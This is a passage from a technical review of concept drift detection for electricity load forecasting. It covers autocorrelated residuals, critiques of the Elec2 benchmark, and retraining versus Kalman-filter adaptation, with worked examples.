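Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 300 MW and an analyst tests whether the average of 1,000 half-hourly residuals differs from zero. If the residuals were independent, the 5% limits would be ±1.96 × 300/√1,000 = ±19 MW. Because they are autocorrelated, their average is only as precise as the average of 53 independent residuals, so the correct limits are ±1.96 × 300/√53 = ±81 MW. With limits of ±19 MW, the test would raise a false alarm about 65% of the time instead of 5%. The analyst would need to average 19,000 residuals,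 or about 13 months of data, for those limits to be correct.

Charts that monitor every record have the same problem. With λ = 0.2, the exponentially weighted average has a standard deviation of 100 MW if the residuals are independent, but about 248 MW if ρ = 0.9. In the second case, it lies outside the chart's ±300 MW limits 23% of the time.

The effect on a martingale can be larger still. Suppose the forecaster's error rate stays at 0.16, but errors cluster, so that a forecast is wrong 58% of the time after a wrong one and 8% of the time after a right one. This gives a lag-one correlation of 0.5. A bettor who knows these rates multiplies the capital by 0.58/0.16 = 3.6 whenever one error follows another. The capital would typically reach 100 after about 48 half-hours, or one day, although nothing has changed. In the colder winter, a bettor who knew the new error rate but ignored the clustering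 needed 173 half-hours to reach 100.

This alarm correctly rejects exchangeability, but it is not evidence of drift. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove that a sequence of zeros and ones in which each value depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones is exchangeable only if it is constant or its values are independent and identically distributed. They also construct a measure of evidence that grows without limit when each value depends on the one before, even if the analyst does not know the probabilities. The 1% limit on false alarms at a capital of 100 therefore does not protect against alarms caused by this dependence.

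### What drift means in dependent data

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that dependence between records changes what drift means, as well as how much evidence the data provide. When records are independent, an analyst can learn the distribution at a given time by collecting more of them in a short window. A grid has only one history, so extra readings from the same window mostly repeat each other, while a longer window may include data from before or after a change. For example, if the same residuals were recorded every minute instead of every half-hour, the 1,000 half-hours would yield 30,000 readings, but these would still carry only as much information as about 53 independent ones.

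Time-series analysts often describe the absence of change as stationarity. Hinder and colleagues call a process stationary if its distribution across many imagined repetitions is the same at every moment. Their example is a process that starts at −1 or 1 with equal probability and switches to the other value once, at a random time. It is stationary because both values are equally likely at every moment, but each run contains an obvious jump that an operator observing that run would want to know about.

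In another example, the data follow a sine wave with a random starting point. Two readings are enough to predict all the rest, yet a standard change-point detector flagged every point as a change. Hinder and colleagues therefore propose looking for unexpected change, which a model cannot handle without retraining. Their test fits one curve, including trends and cycles, to the whole series and checks whether any local pattern remains. In simulations, it was the only method tested that detected a shift in the timing of a cycle. The equivalent in electricity demand would be households moving their evening routine an hour later.

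Whether the test counts a seasonal change as drift depends on which curves the analyst allows. If the curves can include annual cycles, the test does not treat the usual winter change in demand as drift, but a very flexible curve would also fit a real change, and the test would miss it. The experiments used artificial series with regular cycles, so they do not show how well the test would work on load data.

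### Whitening, blocks and resampling

Whitening removes the predictable part of each residual. If x_t is the residual at time t, the whitened value is:

y_t = x_t − ρx_{t−1}

The whitened values are independent if the autocorrelation has the simple form above, so the detector no longer overcounts the evidence. But whitening adds no new evidence, and it shrinks the change the detector is looking for. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lasting shift appears at full size in the first whitened value and at 1 − ρ of its size afterwards. With ρ = 0.9, a shift of 300 MW becomes 30 MW after one half-hour, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only from 300 MW to 131 MW.

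Fan and colleagues build a detector that uses the full-size first step. To set its threshold, they fit a model of the autocorrelation to a period without change, simulate many series from it, and choose a level that only a small share of them ever exceed. On about 800,000 readings from a telecommunications network, their detector flagged 4,030 changes, compared with 3,100 for ordinary whitening and 889 for a detector that ignored autocorrelation. All three had the same target false-alarm rate, so the detector that ignored autocorrelation needed a much higher threshold. The true changes were not recorded, so the extra detections may include false alarms.

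In their simulations, the method did worse than the one that ignored autocorrelation when the correlation was strong and the training period short. Drift in the training period is another problem, because it can be mistaken for autocorrelation. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) proves that a stream with concept drift also has dependence over time. For instance, if independent residuals with a standard deviation of 300 MW shift by 600 MW halfway through the training period, their estimated lag-one correlation will be about 0.5. Whitening with that value would remove half of any later lasting shift.

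Averaging over daily blocks is simpler. If the correlation between successive half-hours is ρ = 0.9, the correlation between successive daily averages is only about 0.12. Treating 21 daily averages as independent would therefore reduce the false-alarm rate in the earlier test from 65% to about 8%. Real weather persists for several days, so weekly blocks may be safer.

The same idea also works for permutation tests, which normally reshuffle single records. Reshuffling whole days or weeks instead preserves the dependence within each block. However, there are only 20 ways to divide six weeks into two windows of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 5%. Eight weeks can be divided into two windows of four in 70 ways, which lowers the minimum to 1.4%.

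When forecasts are full probability distributions, another approach is to bet on where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution, as *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) describes. If every forecast is correct given all earlier outcomes, these positions are uniform and the bets are fair, however strong the autocorrelation in demand. Day-ahead forecasts complicate this because the operator issues a whole day of them before any of the outcomes arrive, so one bet per day would be safer than 48. A forecaster that was never well calibrated would also set off the alarm, so an alarm alone does not show drift.

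### Yesterday's demand as an input

When yesterday's demand is an input, a change in how today's demand depends on the inputs alters tomorrow's inputs. More generally, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) state in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that a change in how the outcome arises can change P(X), the distribution of the inputs, only if at least one input is an effect of the outcome.

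Suppose demand on a certain kind of day averages 10,000 MW, and the model forecasts 4,000 MW plus 0.6 times the previous day's demand. Demand then falls by 500 MW with no change in the weather.

| Day | Input: yesterday's demand | Demand | Forecast | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10,000 MW | 10,000 MW | 10,000 MW | 0 |
| First day | 10,000 MW | 9,500 MW | 10,000 MW | −500 MW |
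| Second day, if the fall lasts | 9,500 MW | 9,500 MW | 9,700 MW | −200 MW |
| Second day, if demand recovers | 9,500 MW | 10,000 MW | 9,700 MW | +300 MW |

On the first day, the fall in demand is concept drift with unchanged inputs. On the second day, the inputs have shifted too, and the residual is smaller because the model has partly adjusted. A monitor that starts on the second day would detect a large input shift and a modest change in the relation between inputs and demand, even though the same fall in demand caused both.

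If demand falls for one day and then recovers, the model forecasts too little demand for the second day. A detector might then report an increase in demand when there was only a brief fall.

A second model that uses only weather and calendar inputs would help separate these cases. Its residual would stay at −500 MW if the fall in demand lasted and return to zero if demand recovered. It would usually forecast less accurately than the first model, so the operator would use it only for diagnosis.

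### The window dilemma

Seasonality and autocorrelation both make the choice of windows important. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, go further and argue that the drift an analyst perceives is a product of the windows and may not match the process behind the data. In their example, each value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. To compare the two ends, an analyst has to decide where to cut the data.

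| Cut at | Average of older part | Average of newer part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| i = 50 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| i = 90 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

An early cut fits the start well and the end badly, and a late cut does the opposite. Every cut shows a difference of 5 instead of the true 10. A stable process would show almost no difference, so the example is better evidence that windows distort the size of a gradual change than that they create a false one.

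Seasons are stronger evidence for the dilemma. In the running example, comparing summer with winter shows a large difference, while comparing two whole years does not, and both results are correct. The analyst can avoid the contradiction by choosing a specific question in advance, such as whether households respond to cold as they did last winter.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection ill-posed because real data streams rarely come with a list of true changes against which to check a detector's yes-or-no answer. Better forecasts after an alarm do not prove that the alarm was right, since retraining on recent data often helps anyway when neighbouring records are similar. They support the argument with experiments on real data streams. They want researchers to study where and how a stream changes, not only when, but they do not conclude that detection is pointless.

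### Judging a monitor without a list of true drifts

One way to measure a monitor's usefulness without verifying each alarm is to count its alarms on data known to be stable. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) did this for 30 days of monitoring without drift. The population stability index, a common measure of change in the shares of records that fall into different bins, raised an alarm on nearly every day when batches had fewer than 200 records. At a batch size of 200, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) raised few false alarms but missed almost all of a strong drift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had the best balance between false alarms and missed drift.

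Stable load data would have to come from a simulation with realistic seasons and autocorrelation, or from reshuffled weeks of the same season. The test must also be long, because a monitor that raises false alarms at random once a year on average still has a 5% chance of raising none in three years.

The operator can also inject known changes into real records, for instance by subtracting the output of imaginary solar panels from a randomly chosen date. This preserves the real weather and autocorrelation. *CaDrift* notes that popular generators of artificial streams, including SEA and STAGGER, produce records without dependence over time, so a low false-alarm rate on them is weak evidence that a detector will raise few false alarms on half-hourly load. Injection tests only whether a detector finds the changes the analyst thought to include.

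A more direct test is to measure how much retraining after an alarm helps. In Oda's artificial streams, retraining after alarms raised accuracy from 0.867 to 0.917 on SEA and from 0.604 to 0.862 on STAGGER, where the relation between inputs and labels had changed. On a third stream, where only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled records and raised accuracy by 0.002. A policy of retraining only when the monitor signalled a changed relation matched the gains on SEA and STAGGER and used no labels on the third stream.

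Detecting drift more accurately may not improve a model's predictions. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found that more correct alarms went with a higher test-then-train error in 12 of 29 combinations of data, model and detector, and with a lower error in only two. But the study counted alarms up to 200 records before a change as correct, and this result was sensitive to that choice.

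To test whether drift detection adds value, the operator should compare a model retrained after each detection with one retrained equally often on fixed dates. If both forecast equally well, any gain in accuracy comes from retraining, not from detecting drift.

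## What does the standard electricity benchmark show?

Researchers have tested many drift detectors on Elec2, a set of records from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia. Michael Harries described the dataset in a 1999 technical report. After reviewing more than 150 papers for *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), Souza, dos Reis and colleagues concluded that Elec2 is probably the most widely used dataset for stream classification and drift detection.

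Elec2 has 45,312 half-hourly records from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998. The main inputs are the price and demand in both New South Wales and neighbouring Victoria, and the power transferred between the two states, all scaled between 0 and 1. The outcome to predict is usually whether the New South Wales price is above ("up") or below ("down") its average over the last 24 hours. Demand is an input, so a high score on Elec2 does not show that a method can forecast demand.

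Versions with eight inputs add the date, the day of the week and the time of day. Any comparison of P(Y|X) between two periods must leave out the date.

### A label that follows the price

Because the label compares the price with a moving average, it can create concept drift by itself. Let p be the current price and m the average over the last 24 hours, so that the label is "up" when p > m. If the price among the inputs is for the same half-hour as the label, then for any price x:

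P(up | p = x) = P(m < x | p = x)

The inputs do not include m, so it is a hidden variable. A price of $40 would usually be "up" in a month when the average is about $30 and "down" in a month when it is about $50. The relation between price and label changes whenever the general price level does, even if the market works as before. Adding m as an input would remove this drift and make the label perfectly predictable.

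The same definition keeps the shares of the two labels stable, with about 42% of labels "up". If all prices doubled overnight, the average would adjust to the new prices within a day. Even if every label on that day were "up", the share over the next 30 days would rise only to about 44%.

Webb and colleagues found little class drift, their term for a change in P(Y). They explain that high class drift would require the price to trend one way for 30 days and then the other way for another 30. Souza and colleagues also found that the share of records in each class barely changed between blocks of 1,000 records, or about three weeks. The definition of the label makes both results likely, so they are poor evidence that the market was stable.

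### The market opening of May 1997

Webb and colleagues also measured changes in the inputs by comparing their distribution in the 30 days before each day with that in the 30 days after. They used the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The distance jumped on 2 May 1997, when a trial national market allowed wholesale trade between New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory.

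The Victorian price, Victorian demand and the transfer between states caused the jump. All three are constant in the data before that date, while the New South Wales price and demand drifted about as much afterwards as before. Actual demand in Victoria must have varied before May 1997 too, so the constant demand values almost certainly stand for missing data. At least part of the largest input shift in Elec2 is therefore a change in what the dataset records.

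Such a change is easy to detect. When a constant input starts to vary continuously, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is at least 0.5 whatever the new distribution is, so with 1,000 reference records, a test at the 5% level would typically raise an alarm after about eight half-hours. But a decision tree trained on the first year could not have split the data on a constant input, so the new values would not affect its forecasts.

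Webb and colleagues' electricity charts show changes in P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y), but not posterior drift, which would measure whether the relation between inputs and label, P(Y|X), changed as well. The 2018 journal version, *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, renames this measure "conditional class drift" and reports it for satellite images of farmland, but again not for Elec2. The conclusion that changes in the inputs dominate the drift after May 1997 therefore does not rest on a comparison with changes in P(Y|X).

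The published charts cannot show whether P(Y|X) changed in Elec2. P(X) can change while P(Y) and P(Y|X) both stay the same. According to the journal version, however, P(Y|X) must have changed if P(X) changes and P(Y) does not. This would imply concept drift in Elec2, where the inputs jumped and the label shares stayed nearly constant. As a counterexample, suppose that in the running example 20 of 100 days are cold, 40 cool and 40 warm, with high demand on 60% of cold days and 10% of both cool and warm days. If 30 of the cool days become warm, the input distribution moves by 0.3, but high demand still occurs on 20% of days and P(Y|X) is the same as before.

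Comparing P(Y|X) directly before and after 2 May 1997 is hardly possible, because the input values in the two periods have almost no overlap. With Webb and colleagues' five bins per input, some later records would share a bin with the old constants. If each of the three inputs matched a fifth of the time, independently of the others, only 1 record in 125 would match on all three. A 30-day window of 1,440 records would then have about 12 matches, too few for a useful comparison.

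An analyst could drop the three inputs and compare the periods using only the New South Wales price and demand. Conditions in Victoria would then be a hidden variable, and any change in how the remaining inputs relate to the label could come from the new trade, the season or the moving average in the label.

### Repeating the last label

*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) showed that a rule that ignores all the inputs and repeats the last label is right 85.3% of the time on Elec2, whereas always predicting "down" is right about 58% of the time.

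If a share π of labels is "up" and successive labels have correlation ρ, the error of this rule is:

2π(1 − π)(1 − ρ)

For Elec2, an error of 14.7% implies that ρ is about 0.70. The label changes about seven times a day, so the rule makes about seven mistakes in its 48 daily forecasts.

The next table applies the formula to the running example, with half-hourly forecasts. The "original rule" predicts high demand in cold weather.

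| | Error of the original rule | Last label, independent outcomes | Last label, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Case A, colder winter | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Case B, better insulation | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Case C, more high demand | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

With a correlation of 0.7, repeating the last outcome has a lower error than the weather rule in every case, although it uses no weather information. Its error falls after the insulation because high demand becomes rarer. A low error on a stream like this therefore does not show that a model has learned the new relation.

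Many adaptive methods did worse than this baseline. Žliobaitė ran ten of them on Elec2, and only two beat it, the better one reaching 88.6% accuracy. Žliobaitė also collected 17 published results, and 11 of them were below the baseline's 85.3%. The highest, 89.6% for DDM, came from only part of the data. More than 40 concept drift experiments had used Elec2 by the time of Žliobaitė's study.

Žliobaitė then showed that a drift detector can appear to work even if it signals drift at random. The experiment used a predictor that chooses the most common label since its last restart, and restarted it at random. Accuracy rises with the number of these false alarms. It is 58% with no restarts, because the predictor always chooses "down", and reaches 85% with a restart after every record, because the predictor then uses only the latest label and becomes the last-label rule.

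The alarms help because each restart discards old labels, and on Elec2 the most recent labels best predict the next one. If successive labels were independent, restarting after every record would lower accuracy from 58% to 51%. A detector that raises too many alarms can therefore score higher on Elec2 than one that raises alarms only when the relation changes.

Souza and colleagues confirmed the baseline's score and found that it was higher than that of Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, that DDM restarted. The baseline also scored higher on two other popular datasets.

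| Dataset | Last label | Naive Bayes with DDM |
|---|---|---|
| Elec2 | 85.33% | 81.23% |
| Forest Covertype | 95.07% | 88.04% |
| Poker-hand | 74.51% | 61.96% |

The Poker-hand dataset shows how much the order of the records can affect the last-label rule's score. In the original version, the rule scores 43%, as expected for independent hands. In a widely used copy that lists the hands in a different, unexplained order, it scores 75%.

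### A re-test in 2026

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared many models on Elec2 and ten other real or partly real data streams. One of the models was an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees in which drift detectors determine which trees to replace. The table gives some of their results for Elec2.

| Model | When it learns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last label | After every record | 84.8% |
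| Adaptive random forest | After every record | 88.3% |
| Adaptive random forest | Every 50 records | 81.1% |
| Random forest, trained on the latest 50 records | Every 50 records | 81.9% |
| Random forest, trained on all records so far | Every 50 records | 78.2% |
| Random forest, trained on the first 100 records | Once | 62.6% |

The adaptive forest's advantage over the last-label rule disappears when it learns only once every 50 records, or about once a day. An ordinary forest with no drift detector, retrained on the same schedule, does slightly better.

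However, comparing the last-label rule with models that learn once a day is unfair, because the rule still receives every label immediately. If it received labels only every 50 records, it would have to repeat one up to 25 hours old. Its accuracy would then fall to about 53%, assuming that the correlation between labels shrinks steadily with time. The true figure may differ, because Žliobaitė found that the correlation rises again every 24 hours. Even so, the forests that learn once a day probably extract useful information from the inputs.

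The same problem affects Kappa-Temporal, a measure that researchers introduced to correct for dependence between labels. It compares a model with the last-label rule:

(accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The adaptive forest scores 0.23 when it learns after every record and −0.24 when it learns every 50 records. The negative score mostly reflects unequal access to labels. Souza and colleagues likewise consider the measure unsuitable for methods that work without true outcomes.

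The static forest's 62.6% may not indicate strong concept drift, because a forest trained on so little data might do badly even if nothing changed. Its 100 half-hours of training data cover about two days in May 1996, when three of the inputs were constant. A better test would train a forest on a full year and leave it unchanged, though on Elec2 that year would fall almost entirely before the market opening.

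Discarding old data seems to help. The forest trained on the latest 50 records beats the one trained on all records so far by 3.7 percentage points. The label's definition may explain much of this gain. Fifty half-hourly records cover 25 hours, almost the same period as the moving average, so a model trained on them can learn roughly the current threshold between "up" and "down".

Restarting the model on a fixed schedule also works well, as the random-alarm experiment would suggest. Naive Bayes scored 76.3% with no restarts, 82.4% with DDM and 82.3% with ADWIN. When Gower-Winter and colleagues restarted it every 60 records, it scored 86.3%. With a decision tree, DDM did as well as the fixed schedule (86.1% against 86.0%).

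Elec2 is unusual among the 11 streams in how much forgetting old data improves accuracy. When all the forests learned on the same delayed schedule, the most accurate on every stream was one of the two retrained forests, and on eight streams it was the one that kept all past data. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it responds to drift. They used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might change some of the rankings.

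### Prediction intervals for interstate transfer

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) provides stronger evidence of natural drift in Elec2, using a different task. Barber, Candès and colleagues predicted the power flow between states from the price and demand in each. They kept only records from 9 a.m. to noon, to reduce the effect of the daily cycle, and dropped the early period in which the transfer is constant. The remaining 3,444 records, at six a day, cover about 574 days, so the results concern the market after it opened, not the jump in May 1997.

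The method puts an interval around each forecast, wide enough to have covered about 90% of past residuals. If the records are exchangeable, the next value should fall inside the interval at least 90% of the time. Barber and colleagues tested the method on the records in their original order and again after shuffling them, which makes them exchangeable. They also tried favoring recent records by giving each record 1% less weight than the one after it.

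| Method | Coverage, original order | Coverage, shuffled | Average width, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 89.9% | 0.565 |
| More weight on recent residuals | 89.0% | 90.8% | 0.606 |
| More weight on recent records in the model as well | 89.3% | 90.8% | 0.527 |

When all records were weighted equally, coverage was too low for a long period in the middle of the data, when the transfer was noisier, and then recovered. Weighting recent records more heavily brought coverage close to the target. Fitting the forecasting model with more weight on recent records also narrowed the intervals, which suggests that the best-fitting relation changed over time.

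Shuffling removes autocorrelation as well as drift, so the difference between the two orders does not measure drift alone. Autocorrelation alone would make the misses cluster, but coverage should still average about 90% over a long enough series. Even if successive misses had a correlation of 0.9, the shortfall of 4.8 percentage points would be about two standard errors.

The experiment does not identify the type of drift. It could be concept drift, in which the transfer became harder to predict at the same prices and demand, or covariate shift, in which prices and demand moved into a range where the transfer was always harder to predict. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) reports a similar failure in the same noisy stretch, but it used the same 3,444 records, so it is not independent confirmation.

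### Better-documented data

Researchers can use Elec2 to test whether a method copes with autocorrelated labels when each true label arrives immediately, provided they compare the method with both the last-label rule and restarts on a fixed schedule. They cannot use it to measure false alarms or detection delays, because nobody has a list of its true drifts. Almost any input detector would find the one change with a well-documented date, 2 May 1997.

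Souza and colleagues built the 11 INSECTS datasets and controlled the changes in them. The task is to identify the species of a flying insect from its wing beats, recorded by an optical sensor. Over about three months, the researchers collected around a million readings from 17 species while varying the temperature between 20°C and 40°C and the humidity between 20% and 90%. Temperature affects how fast the insects beat their wings, so the researchers know when and why the data changed.

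These datasets are better for measuring detection delays, but unlike in load forecasting, the outcome (the species) causes the inputs (the wing beats). Powersupply, another common benchmark, has a similar drawback. It contains hourly data from an Italian electricity company, but the task is to predict the hour of the day from the amount of power supplied.

The French load records around the lockdown of March 2020 are a better choice for studying demand itself, because demand is the outcome, the date of the change is public, and the records include several earlier springs for comparison. They contain only one sudden change of this kind, so they can show how quickly a detector responds to a large shock but not how well it handles the slow spread of insulation or solar panels.

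## What should a deployed load forecaster do when drift is found?

After an alarm, an operator can retrain the forecasting model, reweight its training data, widen its prediction intervals, add an input or do nothing. The best choice depends on what has changed, and retraining after a wrong diagnosis can make the forecasts worse.

### Matching the response to the diagnosis

If the relation between inputs and demand has changed, the model should learn the new one. After the insulation in the running example (case B), the old rule is wrong 22% of the time, compared with 14% for the best new rule. Learning the new rule takes little data. With 15 independent cold half-hours since the change, there is a 95% chance that most show low demand, in which case refitting finds the best rule. The expected error after refitting is therefore 14.4%.

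If familiar inputs have only become more common, the operator can usually leave the model unchanged. In the colder winter (case A), the old rule is still the best one, and refitting it to 15 cold half-hours would raise the expected error from 25% to 27.1%. Each half-hour has a 60% chance of high demand, but there is a 21% chance that most of the 15 will show low demand. The refitted rule would then predict low demand in cold weather, and its overall error would be 35%. Reweighting is safer because it keeps the old cold records. It helps when a model is too simple to fit the whole range of inputs, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation.

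If the inputs lie outside past data, there are no comparable examples to refit the model on or to reweight. Before a record 37°C afternoon, for example, the operator can widen the prediction interval, hold more power in reserve and look for data from a region that has already been that hot.

If a hidden variable caused the drift, the operator should add it to the inputs where possible. Without that input, a refitted model learns only the current average over insulated and uninsulated districts, which goes out of date as more houses get insulation. In the earlier example, refitting reduced the error to 14% and adding insulation as an input reduced it to 12.4%.

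Keeping an outdated model can add more error than refitting one unnecessarily. When a cold snap coincides with households turning down their heating, an operator who blames the weather and keeps the old model has an error of 40%, compared with 20% after refitting. In the colder winter, when only the weather has changed, refitting adds just two percentage points of error, and less with more data. An operator who is unsure should therefore refit a copy of the model and compare it with the original on new records before switching.

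### Retraining after an alarm

Bayram, Aupke and colleagues (2023), in *DA-LSTM*, built a load forecaster that retrains after alarms. It uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. The procedure runs once a day:

1. Estimate the distribution of the day's load readings and the distribution of all earlier readings.
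2. Compute the distance between the two distributions.
3. Find the share of past daily distances that were at least as large. If it is below a level τ, raise an alarm.
4. After an alarm, continue training the network from its stored weights, using only new data. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

The distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

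H is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

This detector monitors P(Y), the distribution of demand, so it cannot separate concept drift from covariate shift. In the running example, the distance from the original distribution is 0.14 in the colder winter, 0.07 after the insulation and 0.27 when high demand becomes more common (case C). The insulation gives the smallest distance, although it is the only one of the three changes after which the rule should change.

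τ works much like a drift threshold, although Bayram and colleagues present the method as not having one. If nothing changes and the days are exchangeable, τ = 0.15 still triggers an update on about 15% of days.

They tested the system on nine Swedish households with readings every ten minutes from 2005 to 2008. Each network trained on roughly ten months of data and forecast the next hour's load over about two months. The costs below are averages of the published cloud-computing costs.

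| When the network is updated | Mean absolute percentage error | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.00% | none |
| After an alarm, τ = 0.07 | 7.36% | €4.69 |
| After an alarm, τ = 0.10 | 6.73% | €6.75 |
| After an alarm, τ = 0.15 | 6.04% | €8.47 |
| Every day | 4.39% | €23.53 |

Daily updating was the most accurate in eight of the nine households. Errors also fell as alarms became more frequent, so the number of updates may matter more than their timing. The study did not test this by comparing alarm-triggered updates with an equal number of updates on fixed dates.

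Daily updating cost about €0.38 per household per day. For a supplier with a separate model for each of a million households, that would be €380,000 a day, and updating only after a drift alarm would save well over half of it. A grid operator with one model of total load has little financial reason to update less often.

### Alarms compared with a schedule

In research on buildings, retraining after drift alarms has improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, over other strategies. *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption* (Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier comparisons. In 2020, Toquica and colleagues forecast solar generation, household demand and indoor temperature. Retraining after alarms gave the lowest average errors, but the strategies differed by only 2 to 5%. In 2022, Mariano-Hernández and colleagues forecast demand in university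 buildings. Retraining every 24 hours did best, but one alarm-based method came close with less than half as many retrainings.

The Aachen group's experiment shows that retraining can do harm. They trained models of 35 heating and ventilation devices on data from 2021 and tested them on data from 2022. The models mostly predicted temperatures and valve positions. After each alarm, the group trained a new model from scratch on only the data since the previous alarm, with a minimum of 28 days.

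For heat exchangers, retraining after a drift alarm reduced the error by 9 to 36% compared with a model that never changed. For boilers, it increased the error in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and detector, by up to 37%. The original boiler models were trained on a full year of data, including a heating season, whereas a replacement might be trained on only a few weeks of autumn data. Derzsi and colleagues did not test retraining on a schedule, so their results show when retraining is useful but not whether alarms are the best way to time it.

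Heidrich and colleagues did make that comparison on electricity load. Their forecaster adds a profile, meaning the typical load for each hour on working or non-working days, to a linear regression that predicts the remainder. The profile can stay fixed after training or keep adjusting:

new profile = 0.7 × old profile + 0.3 × latest load

They added six artificial changes in level to the load of a consumer on a university campus. The table gives the range of errors across the six changes, relative to the error of a forecast that repeats the load from a week earlier.

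| Profile | No retraining | Every 30 days | After an ADWIN alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.86–2.12 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.64–0.83 |
| Continually adjusted | 0.59–0.63 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.59–0.64 |

With a fixed profile, scheduled retraining beat alarm-triggered retraining for all six changes. The alarms reduced total computing time, but only from about three seconds to one, because the model is so simple. With the adjusted profile, retraining made almost no difference. Five working days after a lasting change in level, that profile has adjusted to all but 0.7⁵ = 17% of the change.

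The artificial changes suit this method because they alter only the level of demand, but retraining was also unnecessary for three Portuguese consumers whose records contained real drift. A change in how demand responds to cold is harder to handle, because the profile has no temperature input and the regression coefficients would also have to change.

### Tracking the coefficients with a Kalman filter

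A Kalman filter adjusts a model's coefficients after every observation, so it needs no alarm. Obst and colleagues applied one to their additive model of French demand. They kept the shape of each curve in the model fixed and gave each curve a coefficient that stretches or shrinks it. Let f_t be the list of curve values for the inputs at time t, and θ_t the list of coefficients. The method assumes:

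y_t = θ_tᵀf_t + noise with variance σ²

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + noise with covariance Q

θ_tᵀf_t is the sum of the curve values, each multiplied by its coefficient. Q describes how much the coefficients tend to change from one step to the next.

The filter also stores a matrix P_t, which measures the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. (It is not a probability distribution.) At each step, the filter computes a forecast ŷ_t and its variance v_t, then updates the estimates when the true demand arrives:

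ŷ_t = θ_tᵀf_t

v_t = σ² + f_tᵀP_t f_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (P_t f_t / v_t) × (y_t − ŷ_t)

P_{t+1} = P_t − P_t f_t f_tᵀP_t / v_t + Q

Suppose there is only one coefficient, for a heating effect of 2,000 MW on cold days. It starts at 1 with P = 0.01, and σ is 300 MW. Better insulation then cuts the true effect to 1,400 MW, so the first residual on a cold day is −600 MW, ignoring noise. The forecast variance is 300² + 2,000² × 0.01 = 130,000, and the coefficient changes by:

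(0.01 × 2,000 / 130,000) × (−600) = −0.092

The next cold-day forecast is 185 MW lower, which corrects 31% of the error. On a mild day the heating effect is zero, so the coefficient stays the same.

The choice of Q largely determines how fast the filter learns. With Q = 0.001, a filter that sees only cold days eventually corrects about 19% of each residual, and after ten such days at that rate, 12% of the original error is left. With Q = 0.00001, it corrects only 2%, and 81% is left. A larger Q also makes the filter react more strongly to noise. P grows by Q on every mild day, so after 180 mild days with Q = 0.001, the filter would correct about 89% of the residual on the first cold day of autumn, though most of that residual might be chance.

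*AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2025) therefore optimises Q along with the model's structure. Other researchers fit Q to past data or estimate it with the Viking algorithm while the forecaster is running.

The filter handles many covariate shifts without a diagnosis. If the curves are right, the residuals still average zero after the weather changes, so the coefficients don't move systematically. But if a curve is inaccurate at temperatures that used to be rare, the filter can wrongly rescale the whole curve to fix an error at one end.

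It also widens the forecast interval when the forecast depends more heavily on an uncertain coefficient. With P = 0.01, the standard deviation of the forecast is 361 MW on an ordinary cold day and 500 MW on a day with twice the heating effect. The interval still assumes that the curve has the right shape beyond the range of past data, so it needs a further margin at record temperatures.

### Results on real load

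In the first month of the French lockdown, the filter reduced the error from 4.83% to 3.66%. Obst and colleagues reduced it further, to 2.73%, by greatly increasing the uncertainty in the coefficients at the start of the lockdown so that the model would learn faster. This requires the operator to know the date of the break. A much simpler method, which refits the coefficients daily and gives old data exponentially less weight, reached 3.94%. Before the lockdown, both this method and the filter had an error of 1.26%, compared with 1.39% for the fixed model.

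A temporary correction can make forecasts worse if it is kept too long. The adjustment based on Italian data worked well on the first two days of the lockdown, but from mid-April its error was 6.09%, nearly twice that of the unadapted model, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023), De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues compared the filter with regular refitting in 14 regions of Great Britain. They forecast net load, which is consumption minus the output of small wind and solar generators, and assumed that the data arrived a day late. Always forecasting the average would give an error of 1 in the table.

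| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.635 |
| Refitted every year | same | 0.407 | 0.387 |
| Refitted every day on all data | 0.338 | 0.370 | 0.377 |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| Kalman filter, Q fitted to past data | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.332 |

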